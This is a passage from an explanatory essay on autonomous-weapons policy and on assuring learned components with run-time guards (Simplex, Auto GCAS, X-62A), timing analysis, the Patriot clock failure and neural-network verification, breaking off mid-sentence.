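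They have good evidence that such software is becoming central. Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month, of about 400 types, and coordinates them through a system called Delta. A single drone strike can require three to six people to carry out, so armies have a strong reason to automate the coordination. In March 2026, the Pentagon made its targeting software, the Maven Smart System, a formal programme. Delta and Maven can be useful without selecting targets themselves, so these examples show how much depends on the software but not how often the gap already occurs.

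Just Security's article gives a similar diagnosis but argues for keeping the existing definition. It accepts that autonomy may come to lie in a network of connected platforms, and that nobody knows where AI agents that plan and recommend operations fit into the directive. But it says the Pentagon should clarify the directive's terms with examples, starting with how tightly bounded a target group must be. A new definition wouldn't change the fact that whether a weapon is autonomous depends partly on what its users allow it to do, as the Altius drones show.

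The current text can cover the server and launcher if officials treat them as one weapon. It defines an operator as a person, so an order from a server can't count as an operator's selection. It already provides for networked defence in which the weapon is away from the installation it protects. It also requires a senior review when a modification makes an existing weapon autonomous, unless an exception applies. Connecting a learned selector to an old launcher is such a modification. Stating this clearly would solve most of the problem Bondar and Mande describe.

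The proposed broader wording would extend the directive to any agent in the military "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". That could include software that summarises intelligence for an analyst or decides which ship gets spare parts first. If three senior officials had to review all of it, they would have less time to review systems that select targets and fire without a person's consent. The useful boundary is whether a person still selects the target after the software produces its output and before the weapon fires.

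The directive's 2023 text sets testing duties for AI in weapon systems, but leaves the detailed methods to other documents. It excludes AI outside weapon systems. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the directive doesn't cover the use of AI or specific testing protocols for it, which is true of AI outside weapon systems but leaves out the testing duties for AI inside them.

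### Britain and the United Nations

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) also ties the human role to the circumstances, requiring "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This can be real-time supervision or limits that people set beforehand, so a commander's advance approval could satisfy both the British and American policies. However, Britain rejects weapons without such involvement, whereas the US directive requires a review of most autonomous weapons and bans none. Britain's phrase is no easier to measure than the American "appropriate levels of human judgment", and neither government has published a number of seconds or objects to define its standard.

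Governments have discussed international rules on autonomous weapons since 2013 under a UN treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and in 2016 the treaty's members set up a group of government experts to meet every year. The UN's New Agenda for Peace called in 2023 for a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons by 2026, according to Just Security, which cites disagreement over definitions as one reason for the lack of progress. In 2025 the expert group was still discussing a draft text, including its definitions.

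Any agreed rules will have to deal with defensive weapons. A ban on every machine that selects and engages targets by itself would cover the last line of defence on many warships. An exception for attacks that leave no time for a human decision would need a test for when the time is too short, and Directive 3000.09 doesn't contain one.

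## Guarding a learned component while it runs

When a person has no time to check a learned component, a simpler program can check it instead. The best-known design for this kind of run-time assurance is Simplex, which Lui Sha described in 2001. It lets engineers use a neural network without first proving it correct. Such proofs are still impractical for the large networks in self-driving cars, according to *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026).

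A Simplex system has a learned controller, a monitor and a fallback controller. The fallback is simple enough to verify and usually does something modest, such as braking. Before the system goes into use, engineers work out the set of states from which the fallback can recover. The system then repeats these steps many times a second:

1. The learned controller proposes a command, such as a steering angle.
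2. The monitor predicts where that command would take the system.
3. The monitor checks whether the fallback could still recover from there.
4. If it could, the system carries out the command. Otherwise, the fallback takes control.
5. Once the system is well inside the recoverable region again, the monitor returns control to the learned controller.

The third step is stricter than checking whether the system is safe now. A car travelling at 20 m/s towards a wall ten metres away has not hit anything yet, but no fallback can prevent the crash.

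Returning control to the learned component needs a separate rule, because a system that switches both ways at the same boundary may flip between controllers many times a second. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) built a guard for a neural network that balances a pendulum upright. Their monitor calculates an instability index, which is 0 when the pendulum is balanced and 1 at the edge of the region from which the fallback can recover. The fallback takes over when the index reaches 1 and returns control only when it drops to 0.1. The team left out the prediction in step 2 to save computing time. They never saw the omission cause a failure, but they acknowledge that a guarantee would require the prediction.

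The same monitor catches late outputs by checking every 2 ms whether a new command has arrived. The network's commands must arrive within 4 ms, and the slowest of 10,000 took 3.976 ms. Calculating the index took at most 0.0004 ms.

### Thirty-six metres from the obstacle

A guard works only if it acts early enough:

*time to detect + time to switch + time to recover < time until the system reaches the unsafe boundary*

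Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle, and its fallback brakes at 8 m/s². Stopping takes 20² ÷ (2 × 8) = 25 metres. Detecting the danger and switching take 0.3 seconds, during which the car covers 6 metres. The estimate of the obstacle's position may be wrong by 5 metres. The fallback therefore has to take over at least 36 metres away:

*takeover distance = speed² ÷ (2 × braking) + speed × delay + position error*

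For a braking car, distances are easier to compare than times. At a steady 20 m/s, the car would reach a boundary 36 metres away in 1.8 seconds, while detecting, switching and stopping take 2.8 seconds. The car still stops in time because braking slows it down, so the calculated time to the boundary has to account for the fallback's braking.

The result depends on the accuracy of the figures used to calculate it. If a slippery road halves the braking deceleration to 4 m/s², the takeover distance rises to 61 metres. A guard that still waited until 36 metres could hit the obstacle at 14 m/s.

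Engineers can't simply choose a very cautious distance either. A driver who keeps a gap of 1.5 seconds at 20 m/s is 30 metres behind the car ahead. A guard that treated every car ahead as stationary would brake constantly in normal traffic.

### When the guard removes the benefit

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, simulated a delivery robot that must stay within one metre of its path. On a course with sharp corners, a deliberately undertrained network strayed by up to 2.75 metres. With a guard, it strayed by at most 0.94 metres. The fully trained network also broke the limit when it ran alone:

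| Controller | Largest deviation | Average speed |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network alone | 1.38 m | 0.73 m/s |
| Trained network with guard | 0.71 m | 0.49 m/s |
| Fallback alone | 0.54 m | 0.49 m/s |
| A more flexible handwritten controller | 0.73 m | 0.95 m/s |

The guard made the network safe, but the guarded robot was no faster than the fallback alone, so the network contributed almost nothing on this course. One reason is that the fallback had to keep control for at least 12.45 seconds after each takeover, the longest recovery time the team calculated. The more flexible handwritten controller stayed within the limit at nearly twice the speed.

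The team had estimated the fallback's recoverable region from nearly 1.2 million simulations, which predicted a deviation of at most 0.68 metres. The guarded robot exceeded this because the course had sharper corners than the simulated paths. With the undertrained network, it deviated by 0.94 metres, only six centimetres inside the one-metre limit.

### Looking further ahead

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a later design that replaces the fixed wait with a check that the robot has returned close to its path. The design also gives the robot two fallbacks, a fast one and a slower one that can recover from more positions. The learned controller keeps control as long as at least one fallback could recover from the predicted state.

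In the team's mathematical model, predicting one control cycle ahead (0.05 seconds) kept the robot within a metre of its path in all 4,000 runs. Having two fallbacks let the main controller stray an average of 0.44 metres before a takeover, compared with 0.41 metres with the slower fallback alone.

The real robot behaved differently. The team deliberately introduced faults while it drove in circles, and varied how far ahead the monitor predicted. Adding up their results for one and two fallbacks gives these totals:

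| Prediction | Takeovers | Times the robot broke the one-metre limit | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 48 | 27 | 11.44 m |
| 0.25 s | 58 | 36 | 2.31 m |
| 0.50 s | 129 | 3 | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | 70 | 0 | 0.68 m |

The proof was correct for the model, but the model left out effects such as wheel slip and motor delays. The robot needed a prediction fifteen times longer than the model suggested. Even then, 70 takeovers without a violation show only that the true failure rate is below about 4%, with 95% confidence.

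All three violations at 0.5 seconds happened with both fallbacks available, after the monitor had switched straight to the faster one. Adding a second fallback for recovery therefore also introduced a new way for the system to fail.

In the final test, a network trained to imitate a human driver steered the robot around an urban course three times, with the monitor predicting 0.6 seconds ahead. The fallbacks took over about once per run, for at most 1.05 seconds, and the robot stayed within 0.41 metres of its path. These figures exclude takeovers at the start and end of the course, where jumps in the planned path triggered the fallbacks. In one of the circle tests, a similar jump caused a needless takeover lasting a single cycle. Such a takeover hardly matters for a delivery robot, but it could be serious in an aircraft if it happened at the wrong moment.

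The monitor took an average of 0.028 ms of the 50 ms available per cycle. The slowest of the 81,749 measured cycles took 4.13 ms, almost 150 times the average, and nobody has shown that a cycle can't take longer.

### Calculating the safe region during operation

Another approach is to run a reachability analysis in every cycle, which calculates all the states the system could reach next. This can allow the learned controller more freedom than a region worked out in advance, because it considers only the current situation rather than every situation the system might meet. But the calculation has to allow for uncertainty at each step, and these allowances add up, so a long prediction may trigger a takeover when there is no danger.

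Time is the larger problem. Jäger and colleagues write that accurate methods for complicated motion are usually too slow to run during operation. Their own analysis took about 100 minutes per fallback on a laptop, so they ran it beforehand for many small ranges of path curvature. In operation, the monitor only combines the stored regions that match the path ahead. They also describe designs that check commands during operation. These designs need a stored safe plan to use if the check runs out of time.

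### Guards on perception

The guards described so far depend on accurate information about where the obstacles are. If a network fails to recognise a parked car, a monitor that relies on the same network will not trigger braking for it.

Bansal and colleagues give the guard a detector of its own. It looks for solid objects in lidar measurements (distances measured with a laser) and does not try to classify them. Detection is guaranteed when:

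*obstacle height ≥ k × distance + b*

The constants k and b depend on the sensor and the software. If k were 0.01 and b were 0.2 metres, the guard would be guaranteed to detect an obstacle 36 metres away only if the obstacle was at least 56 cm tall. The formula therefore sets a maximum safe speed for each obstacle height.

The team tested the guard in a driving simulator, with ten runs in each situation. In every run, they made the learned driver miss an obstacle.

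| Driver | Collisions with an obstacle in its lane | Routes finished with an obstacle in the next lane |
|---|---|---|
| Learned driver alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| With guard | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| With guard that also uses learned lane detection | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The simple guard prevented every collision but also stopped the car for harmless obstacles beside it. Given the lane's position, the guard only released the accelerator in most of those cases. In another simulator, the guard reported the obstacle to the planning software instead of braking at once, and the car got past in 29 of 39 runs.

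The team proves that a guard may use learned information if that information doesn't depend on the guarded component and isn't one of its inputs. For example, a guard on obstacle detection may use lane detection, but it must not use the output of a learned step that also feeds the obstacle detector, because one error in that step could cause errors in both the detector and its guard.

Even a permitted input increases the risk when two errors occur together. Suppose a lane error leads to an unsafe action 10% of the time and a missed obstacle leads to one 90% of the time. If both errors occur, the unguarded car acts unsafely 91% of the time and the car with the simple guard 10%. If lane errors also mislead the improved guard half the time, the car with that guard acts unsafely about 50% of the time. In the experiment, one driving model produced both the lane and obstacle outputs from the same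 camera and lidar, so a common cause could have produced both errors. The guarantee also assumes working sensors and stationary obstacles.

Nesti and colleagues separated the inputs further on a small rover, whose steering software can use a camera and lidar while its guard uses only lidar. When they threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the guard ordered a stop within 100 ms. In a simulated attack that doubled the network's speed limit to 2 m/s, the guard slowed the rover near the walls, and the rover finished the course. But the team had kept the guard's side zones small, partly to avoid needless stops in a narrow corridor and partly because the network could not normally exceed 1 m/s. Since the attack raised that limit, one successful run is weak evidence that the sides are safe.

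Aircraft landing systems have more independent evidence. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) describes a network that finds the runway in camera images. Other software checks whether the result is geometrically consistent and compares it with satellite navigation and the airport's radio landing system. A guard can also use an "unknown" answer, which Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* for conditions a component's designers did not assume.

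### Fighters that pull up by themselves

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) has protected F-16 pilots since September 2014. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with the terrain, and if it predicts a crash, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. According to Defence Blog, the system needs no action from the pilot, but the pilot can override it. Auto GCAS guards a human pilot, but the arrangement is the same as for a learned controller.

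*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, a page from AFRL, the US Air Force laboratory that developed the system, credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* counts 12 F-16s and 13 pilots, and The EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* adds three F-22s. According to AFRL, 75% of F-16 deaths happen when a working aircraft hits the ground, and the system can prevent 98% of such crashes. If both figures are right, it could prevent almost three-quarters of F-16 deaths.

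Two cases from 2020 show why the guard has to act without the pilot's consent. Popular Science reports that two pilots lost consciousness during hard manoeuvres. The system took over about 2,600 feet above the ground in one case and about 4,000 feet in the other. Both pilots woke during the pull-up and helped recover the aircraft.

The guard also acts as late as it can. In its first save, it pulled an F-16 out of a steep attack dive "at the very last possible second", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Acting late lets pilots fly low when they intend to, but it requires accurate terrain data and a reliable prediction of the pull-up. None of these tallies includes needless pull-ups, so they show the system's benefit but not all of its drawbacks.

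### The X-62A

The X-62A is a modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses to test flight software. Learned agents can fly it, and *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes it as capable of live air-to-air engagements. The paper's team trained another kind of network for live autonomous flight within six months, whereas earlier projects could take years. When networks can be retrained that quickly, it helps to have a guard that doesn't depend on how the network works, because engineers don't have to verify the guard again for each new version.

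Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested such a guard on the X-62A in September 2024, with a human pilot in the role of the untrusted controller. The guard repeatedly simulates its fallback, a level turn through 180 degrees, and finds how close that turn would come to any limit. It then mixes the two sets of commands:

*command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × fallback's command, where λ = e^(−β × margin)*

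The margin is how close the simulated turn comes to a limit, and β sets how early the guard becomes noticeable. If the margin is in seconds and β is 1, the fallback has 5% of the control at three seconds, 37% at one second and all of it at zero.

The guard completed all 14 tests over five flights. The pilot tried to climb above 22,700 feet and descend below 18,700 feet, but the guard kept the aircraft between those altitudes. It also kept the aircraft inside a boundary on the map. In a test that limited the forces on the pilot to between 0.2 and 4 g, the aircraft exceeded the limits by fractions of a g because it responds to commands with a slight delay.

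Mixing the network's commands with the fallback's avoids sudden changes of control, but Jäger and colleagues point out that two sensible commands can cancel each other. If the network steers left around an obstacle and the fallback steers right, averaging the two commands may lead straight into it. Singletary and colleagues prove that their mixture stays within the limits, but the proof uses a simplified aircraft model without wind.

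The evidence for guarding a learned pilot is weaker. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) tested a guard on a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, but only in a simulation of the X-62A. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) describes a cautious plan for a real flight with a neural network flying as wingman. The plan allowed only two aircraft, in clear weather, within fixed altitude limits and on preplanned routes, with a safety pilot ready to take over. The human-pilot tests are still relevant because the guard's design relies on few assumptions about where commands come from, although a network can change its commands much faster than a pilot can move a stick.

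### Braking for nothing

Automatic emergency braking reverses the usual roles, because the guard often contains a learned component and the untrusted controller is a person. The guard therefore lacks the verified monitor that Simplex requires.

Nearly all new US cars now have automatic braking, but the regulator has proposed delaying the stricter federal rule, which suggests the systems still need to improve.

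Perez reports that the proposal covers possible collisions with vehicles ahead at up to 90 mph and with pedestrians at up to 45 mph. It also calls for better performance in the dark and for systems that detect their own malfunctions. The pedestrian limit is about 20 m/s, so under the earlier assumptions, the car would have to recognise a pedestrian 36 metres away, even at night. At 90 mph, it would have to recognise a stationary vehicle about 118 metres away.

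The false-activation test in NHTSA's rule can show that a car ignores certain harmless scenes, but not how often it brakes needlessly on real roads. The error rate per check has to be extremely low, because a system that checks the road ten times a second will brake needlessly about once every 28 hours of driving even if it errs in only one check per million.

Waiting for several detections in a row reduces false activations but delays the response. At ten checks a second, requiring three detections adds 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 20 m/s travels 4 metres. Uber's test car waited one second for the same reason and travelled about 20 metres in that time.

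### What a guard can do for a weapon

A robot can safely remain stopped, and an aircraft can keep flying after it pulls up, but a defensive weapon has no comparable safe state because firing is irreversible and holding fire can be fatal. Engineers can't verify either action as a safe fallback without knowing what a detected object is, which the learned component was supposed to determine.

The boundary is also impossible to measure directly. Auto GCAS can compare the aircraft's height with a map of the terrain, but no sensor measures hostility. A monitor could check speed, course and friendly replies, but it would be a second classifier with its own errors.

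If the monitor uses the same track as the classifier, an error such as two swapped tracks will mislead both, and every check may pass. Bansal and colleagues rule out this arrangement. Their proof concerns cars, but it depends only on which component feeds which, so the reasoning also applies to weapons.

Some parts of an engagement are still suitable for a guard:

| What to guard | What the monitor checks | Fallback | Remaining weakness |
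|---|---|---|---|
| Firing sector | Where the weapon is pointing | Block the shot | A real threat may come from a blocked direction |
| Protected zone | The expected flight path and interception point | Block the shot or change the plan | The track's position may be wrong |
| Advance permission | The time and the number of shots | Require consent | An attack may outlast the permission |
| Sensor health | Whether friendly-reply equipment and data links work | Require consent | Consent may take too long |
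| Interceptor in flight | New evidence before the last abort point | Abort, where the weapon allows it | The new evidence may repeat the old error |

Enforcing firing sectors is closest to the original Simplex design, because the monitor can measure the weapon's angle without using the track. The timing condition still applies, so if a gun turns at 60 degrees a second, a guard with a 0.1-second delay has to block fire at least 6 degrees before the edge of the sector.

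Protected zones need a margin for old and inaccurate data. If the position of a friendly aircraft is two seconds old and the aircraft flies at 250 m/s, it may have moved 500 metres. A possible measurement error of 100 metres brings the margin to 600 metres. The monitor has to keep repeating the check until launch, even after the plan has passed.

Aborting comes closest to returning a weapon to safety. In the ship example, the crew could abort during the first six seconds of the interceptor's flight, enough time for about three more looks from a radar that looks every two seconds. With the more accurate classifier described earlier, three independent looks that all indicated an aircraft would cut the probability that the object is a missile from 99% to about 1.4%. But whatever caused the first mistake will probably affect those looks too, so a radio call or a second sensor would be more useful.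 Aborting is dangerous if the object is a missile, because there may be no time to fire again.

Monitoring sensor health could change who has the authority to fire, though it wouldn't identify the object. If the friendly-reply equipment failed, the guard could switch the weapon from firing unless the crew vetoes to firing only if the crew consents. On Gettysburg, where people already made the decision, a prominent warning could have alerted the crew that a missing reply meant very little. But against a fast object, the crew may have too little time to consent.

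A second classifier with its own sensor can at least reveal disagreement while there is time to check again. If the two classifiers still disagree at the deadline, the weapon uses the default a commander chose in advance.

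## Showing before use that a component is correct and fast enough

Guards cover only part of a defensive chain, because no monitor can measure whether an aircraft is hostile. Before a learned component is used in the rest of the chain, engineers have to show that its output will be right and will arrive in time. A good result on one doesn't imply a good result on the other.

### Constant work, varying time

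A typical network does the same arithmetic for every input of a given size, whether an image shows an empty sky or twenty aircraft. This makes it easier to time than a multiple-hypothesis tracker, whose work grows with the number of objects, although the arithmetic is only part of the latency.

The processor also has to fetch the network's weights from memory, which other programs use too. Fetching 20 megabytes at 10 gigabytes per second takes 2 ms. If another program uses half of that bandwidth, the fetch takes 4 ms.

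Graphics processors can also add delays. A short job may have to wait until a long one finishes, and jobs that run at the same time slow each other down. In simulations for *ML Inference Scheduling with Predictable Latency* (2025), two batches of work sharing a graphics processor took about 1.5 times as long as expected in bad cases. The CPU can also be late in starting a job. *GPU-resident Execution for Timing-predictable Sensor Processing Systems* (2026) found that background programs raised the worst latencies even when the program starting the jobs had a CPU core to itself. Having the graphics processor start its own jobs removed those delays, but programs still competed for its caches and memory.

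Batching, or processing several inputs together, uses hardware efficiently but can delay the earliest input. If a camera delivers 30 images a second and the software collects eight before starting, the first image is already 233 ms old when the network receives it.

Accuracy tests don't reveal late outputs. *Architectural Isolation as a Timing Safety Primitive for Edge AI Medical Devices* (2026) timed a neural network against a 100 ms limit on a chip that combines an ordinary processor and a graphics processor. On the ordinary processor, the network took about 33 ms when other work used a quarter of the processor's capacity. Under a combination of loads, about a quarter of its outputs missed the limit and 1% took more than 165 ms, yet its accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. On the graphics processor, which had reserved memory capacity, 99% of outputs arrived within about 11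 ms under every load.

### From 9 to 165 milliseconds

*BALLAST* (Mogollon-Gutierrez, Homaei and colleagues, 2026) timed one learned model on several processors. The model is part of a system that protects a water-treatment plant by changing its network addresses so that intruders cannot map them. Before each change, the model predicts the effect on the plant, and a guard blocks changes that look unsafe. The plant's controllers run a cycle every 500 ms, and the team allowed a tenth of that, 50 ms, for the decision.

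| Processor | Average | 99th percentile | Within 50 ms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workstation, one core | 8.67 ms | 8.70 ms | Yes |
| Jetson Orin Nano, one core | 165.4 ms | 166.7 ms | No |
| Jetson Orin Nano, graphics processor | 6.06 ms | 6.19 ms | Yes |
| Raspberry Pi 5, one core | 105.2 ms | 105.6 ms | No |

The Jetson and the Raspberry Pi are small, cheap boards of the kind that might be used in a control cabinet. The model did the same billion or so operations on each processor, but one Jetson core took 19 times as long as one workstation core. So a supplier who quotes 9 ms from a workstation has shown very little about how fast the model will run on the equipment where it will be used.

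The table covers 32 sets of sensor readings processed together, but a real decision needs only three. The team estimates that the Jetson core would meet the limit if it processed the three together (27.4 ms), but not if it processed them one after another (53.4 ms).

Heat could use up the remaining margin. Chips lower their clock speed when they get too hot, and if the Jetson core's clock fell by half, the 27.4 ms time would rise to about 55 ms. A short test may miss this slowdown. The 5,000 timed runs on the Jetson's graphics processor took only about half a minute, which may be too short for a board in a closed cabinet to reach its working temperature.

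### A percentile is not a limit

A 99th percentile of 10 ms means that one output in a hundred takes longer than 10 ms, which at 30 images a second happens about every three seconds. Whether the component meets a hard deadline depends on how long those slow outputs take, and the percentile doesn't show that.

Percentiles are also easy to combine wrongly, because the sum of the stages' 99th percentiles isn't always an upper limit on the 99th percentile of the whole path. Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues treated it as one. On the workstation, the whole path from the model's prediction to a changed network took 21.9 ms on average, and the 99th percentiles of its six stages added up to 37.1 ms. If each stage independently runs very late 0.9% of the time, none of the six 99th percentiles will reflect those delays, but about 5% of decisions will include at least one very late stage.

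The worst-case execution time is a different kind of figure. Analysts derive it from the program and the hardware instead of taking it from a sample:

*worst-case time ≤ sum over all steps of (longest computing time + longest wait for data)*

The sum is valid only if the total delay is never more than the individual delays added together. On many processors, a small delay can change the order of later work and cause a larger delay elsewhere. *MultiVic* (2025) describes a processor designed to avoid this by giving each core its own memory and fixing the order of work in advance. Only the main memory still varies in speed, so the analysis has to assume its slowest case.

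On shared graphics processors, a guaranteed bound on running time may be too long to be useful. According to *DARIS* (2025), an earlier system called Clockwork made worst-case times predictable by running one network at a time, which reduced the processor's throughput. *DARIS* predicts each network's running time from its slowest recent runs. This suits soft deadlines but doesn't give a guaranteed bound, because the next run could be slower than any recent one.

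A proven bound on a component's running time is the strongest evidence that it will meet a hard deadline. Without one, the system needs a default for late outputs and enough time for that default to work.

### The clock that had run for 100 hours

On 25 February 1991, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an army barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. A Patriot battery was protecting the nearby air base, but it could not track the missile and never fired. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, traces the failure to a small error in how the battery's computer calculated time.

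The computer counted time in tenths of a second from when it started, then converted the count to seconds using 24 binary digits. A tenth has no exact binary form, just as a third has no exact decimal form, so the result was slightly too low and the error grew with the count. The radar used this time to predict where a missile would appear next, and processed only echoes inside a gate around that point. The faster the missile, the further a clock error moved the gate:

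*shift of the gate = clock error × missile speed*

| Hours since start | Clock error | Shift of the gate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 s | 7 m |
| 8 | 0.0275 s | 55 m |
| 20 | 0.0687 s | 137 m |
| 100 | 0.3433 s | 687 m |

After about 20 hours, the missile was outside the gate. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100.

Two weeks before the attack, on 11 February, the Army's Patriot office received data that Israeli crews had recorded on their own Patriots, showing a 20% shift after eight hours. Officials corrected the software but assumed that no other crews ran their batteries that long, and they didn't work out when the error would make the system useless. On 21 February they warned crews about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. Restarting the computer, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock. The corrected software reached Dhahran on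 26 February, the day after the attack.

The fault involved no machine learning, and a worst-case timing analysis would not have found it, because a calculation can meet its deadline while using an inaccurate clock value. The designers had expected Patriot to move often and run for only a few hours in one place, and the system would have passed a test of that length. The Army later added an endurance test, which is also needed for any component that keeps a running clock, count or history.

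### Forty-five networks in three megabytes

The strongest evidence of correctness is a mathematical proof covering every input in a stated range. The best-known example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. Its developers first stored its advice for each situation in a table of more than two gigabytes, which raised concerns about whether it would fit on certified aircraft computers. They then trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table in less than three megabytes.

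Each network receives five numbers: the distance and direction to the other aircraft, its heading, and both aircraft's speeds. It scores five possible pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score. The previous advice and the time until the aircraft reach the same height determine which of the 45 networks to use.

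Engineers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, point out that such tests cannot rule out faults in a network, because there are always untested inputs between the tested ones. They wrote down properties of the following form and built a program to check them:

*for every input in region R, the output is in set S*

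The program searches for a counterexample, an input in R whose output is outside S. If it can show that none exists, the property holds for every input in R.

The search is hard because each of the 300 nodes in an ACAS Xu network can be on or off. A node is on when its input is positive, and it then outputs that input unchanged. Otherwise it is off and outputs zero. If engineers knew which nodes were on, the network would reduce to linear equations, but 300 nodes have about 10⁹⁰ possible combinations.

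A small network shows how a program can avoid trying them all. Let its output be *y = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1)*, with x between 0 and 2, and suppose the property to prove is that y never exceeds 1.5. The first term is at most 2 and the second is at least 0, but these bounds only show that y is at most 2. Splitting the range at x = 1 gives a tighter bound. Up to x = 1, the second term is zero, so y equals x. Above 1, both terms are positive and y is exactly 1. The output therefore never exceeds 1, which proves the property.

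Reluplex delays such splits. It lets a node's input and output disagree for a while, tries to repair the mismatch, and splits only after several repairs. Splitting about a tenth of the nodes was often enough to settle the rest. The main results were:

| Situation | Property | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower aircraft | Score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | Proved for 41 networks; 4 ran out of time |
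| Similar situation | "Clear of conflict" never has the worst score | Proved for 1 network; false for 35 |
| Aircraft directly ahead | Never "clear of conflict" | Proved for 42 networks |
| Aircraft close and approaching from the left | Always "strong right" | Proved for the one network tested |
| Large height difference | Never a strong turn | Ran out of time |
| Large height difference after "weak left" | Only "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | False |

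The last result was a real fault, because the network disagreed with the table it was meant to reproduce. The developers planned to retrain it. But the property in the second row was too strict. Its 35 failures were acceptable because the networks are meant to favour repeating their previous advice. People still have to decide which properties matter, and a program can prove only the properties they specify.

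### Proofs in under two minutes

In 2017, each of the 41 proofs in the first row took an average of 2.7 hours. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools have now settled all 186 ACAS Xu questions, within a limit of 116 seconds each. The tools proved 139 properties and found counterexamples to the other 47. Most leading tools combine quick estimates with splitting, as in the small example, and run many pieces at once on a graphics processor.

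The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the main track's 3,373 questions. Its results varied widely:

| Networks | Questions | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Image classifier with 138 million parameters | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Simplified object detector | 72 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Small vision transformers | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
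| Road-sign classifiers | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

Size is no longer the main obstacle, since the tool settled every question about the largest classifier. But most of the image properties are narrow. For the transformers, the question was whether the label stays the same when no pixel changes by more than 1/255 of its full range. These networks label only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly, so proving that small changes don't alter the label does not show that the label is right.

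The tools can also be wrong. Eight of the 13 gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample, including the winner, which did so once. Another tool reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions, but a false proof there would be hard to detect because the benchmark's designers had removed images with known counterexamples. Rounding is another weakness, because many tools analyze the network as if its arithmetic were exact, but it runs on rounded numbers.

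Ladner and colleagues want future tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check, so that nobody has to trust the tools themselves. This matters more as AI begins to write such tools. Two researchers built the runner-up tool in two months, mainly with the AI model Claude Opus 4.8, and the tool gave no incorrect answers.

### From the network to the whole loop

Proving that ACAS Xu advises "strong right" when it should does not prove that aircraft won't collide. Whether they collide also depends on how quickly the aircraft turns, what the other aircraft does, how accurate the sensors are and how late the advice arrives. Katz and colleagues left the proof of collision avoidance for future work.

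*Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) describes how to prove that the whole loop of controller and machine stays safe. Engineers look for a function B, called a barrier function, that is at least zero in every starting state and negative in every unsafe one. If B can never fall below zero while the loop runs, the system never becomes unsafe.

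For a car approaching a wall, B can be the spare distance:

*B = distance − speed² ÷ (2 × braking)*

The car in the earlier takeover example needs 25 metres to stop from 20 m/s. If it is 30 metres from the wall, B is 5. Under full braking, the distance to the wall and the braking distance shrink together, so B stays at 5 and the car stops safely. But if recognising the wall takes 0.3 seconds, the car travels another 6 metres first and B falls to −1. A proof about the loop must therefore cover the worst-case execution time as well as the network.

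The computation needed for such proofs grows quickly with the number of quantities involved. Checking ten values of each quantity takes 100 checks for two quantities, 100,000 for five and a trillion for twelve. Henzinger and colleagues propose checking only the states the system could soon reach, which turns the proof into a monitor that runs during operation.

Complete proofs are already possible for small loops. In the 2026 competition, two tools settled all 80 questions about the stability of a simulated drone and proved 68 of the properties. However, the simulation replaced the physics with a second network trained to imitate the drone's motion, so the proofs apply to the real drone only as far as that imitation is accurate. The proof for the delivery robot described earlier was similarly limited because it left out wheel slip and motor delays.

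### No formula for hostile

"The aircraft is directly ahead" is easy to write as a property because distance and direction are among the network's inputs. A property for "the network recognises hostile aircraft" would have to cover every input that comes from a hostile aircraft, and nobody can describe that set in terms of radar echoes or pixels. Anyone who could would be able to identify aircraft with that description and would not need the network.

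Two jets of the same type can produce identical radar echoes while one is attacking and the other is returning to its base. A classifier that receives only the echo must give both the same label, so it will be wrong about one of them. No possible network could meet a requirement to label every such jet correctly, however much computing power is available.

Engineers can still prove narrower properties. They could prove that small changes to a recorded echo don't change its label, but the label could still be wrong. It would be more useful to prove that the network never gives a high hostile score when its inputs include a valid friendly reply. A handwritten rule could enforce that more simply, but neither the proof nor the rule would help if the equipment that receives the replies had failed.

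### Three thousand trials without a failure

Where no proof is possible, the evidence has to come from trials. If a component fails with probability p on each trial, and trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below p, engineers need that chance to be at most 5%:

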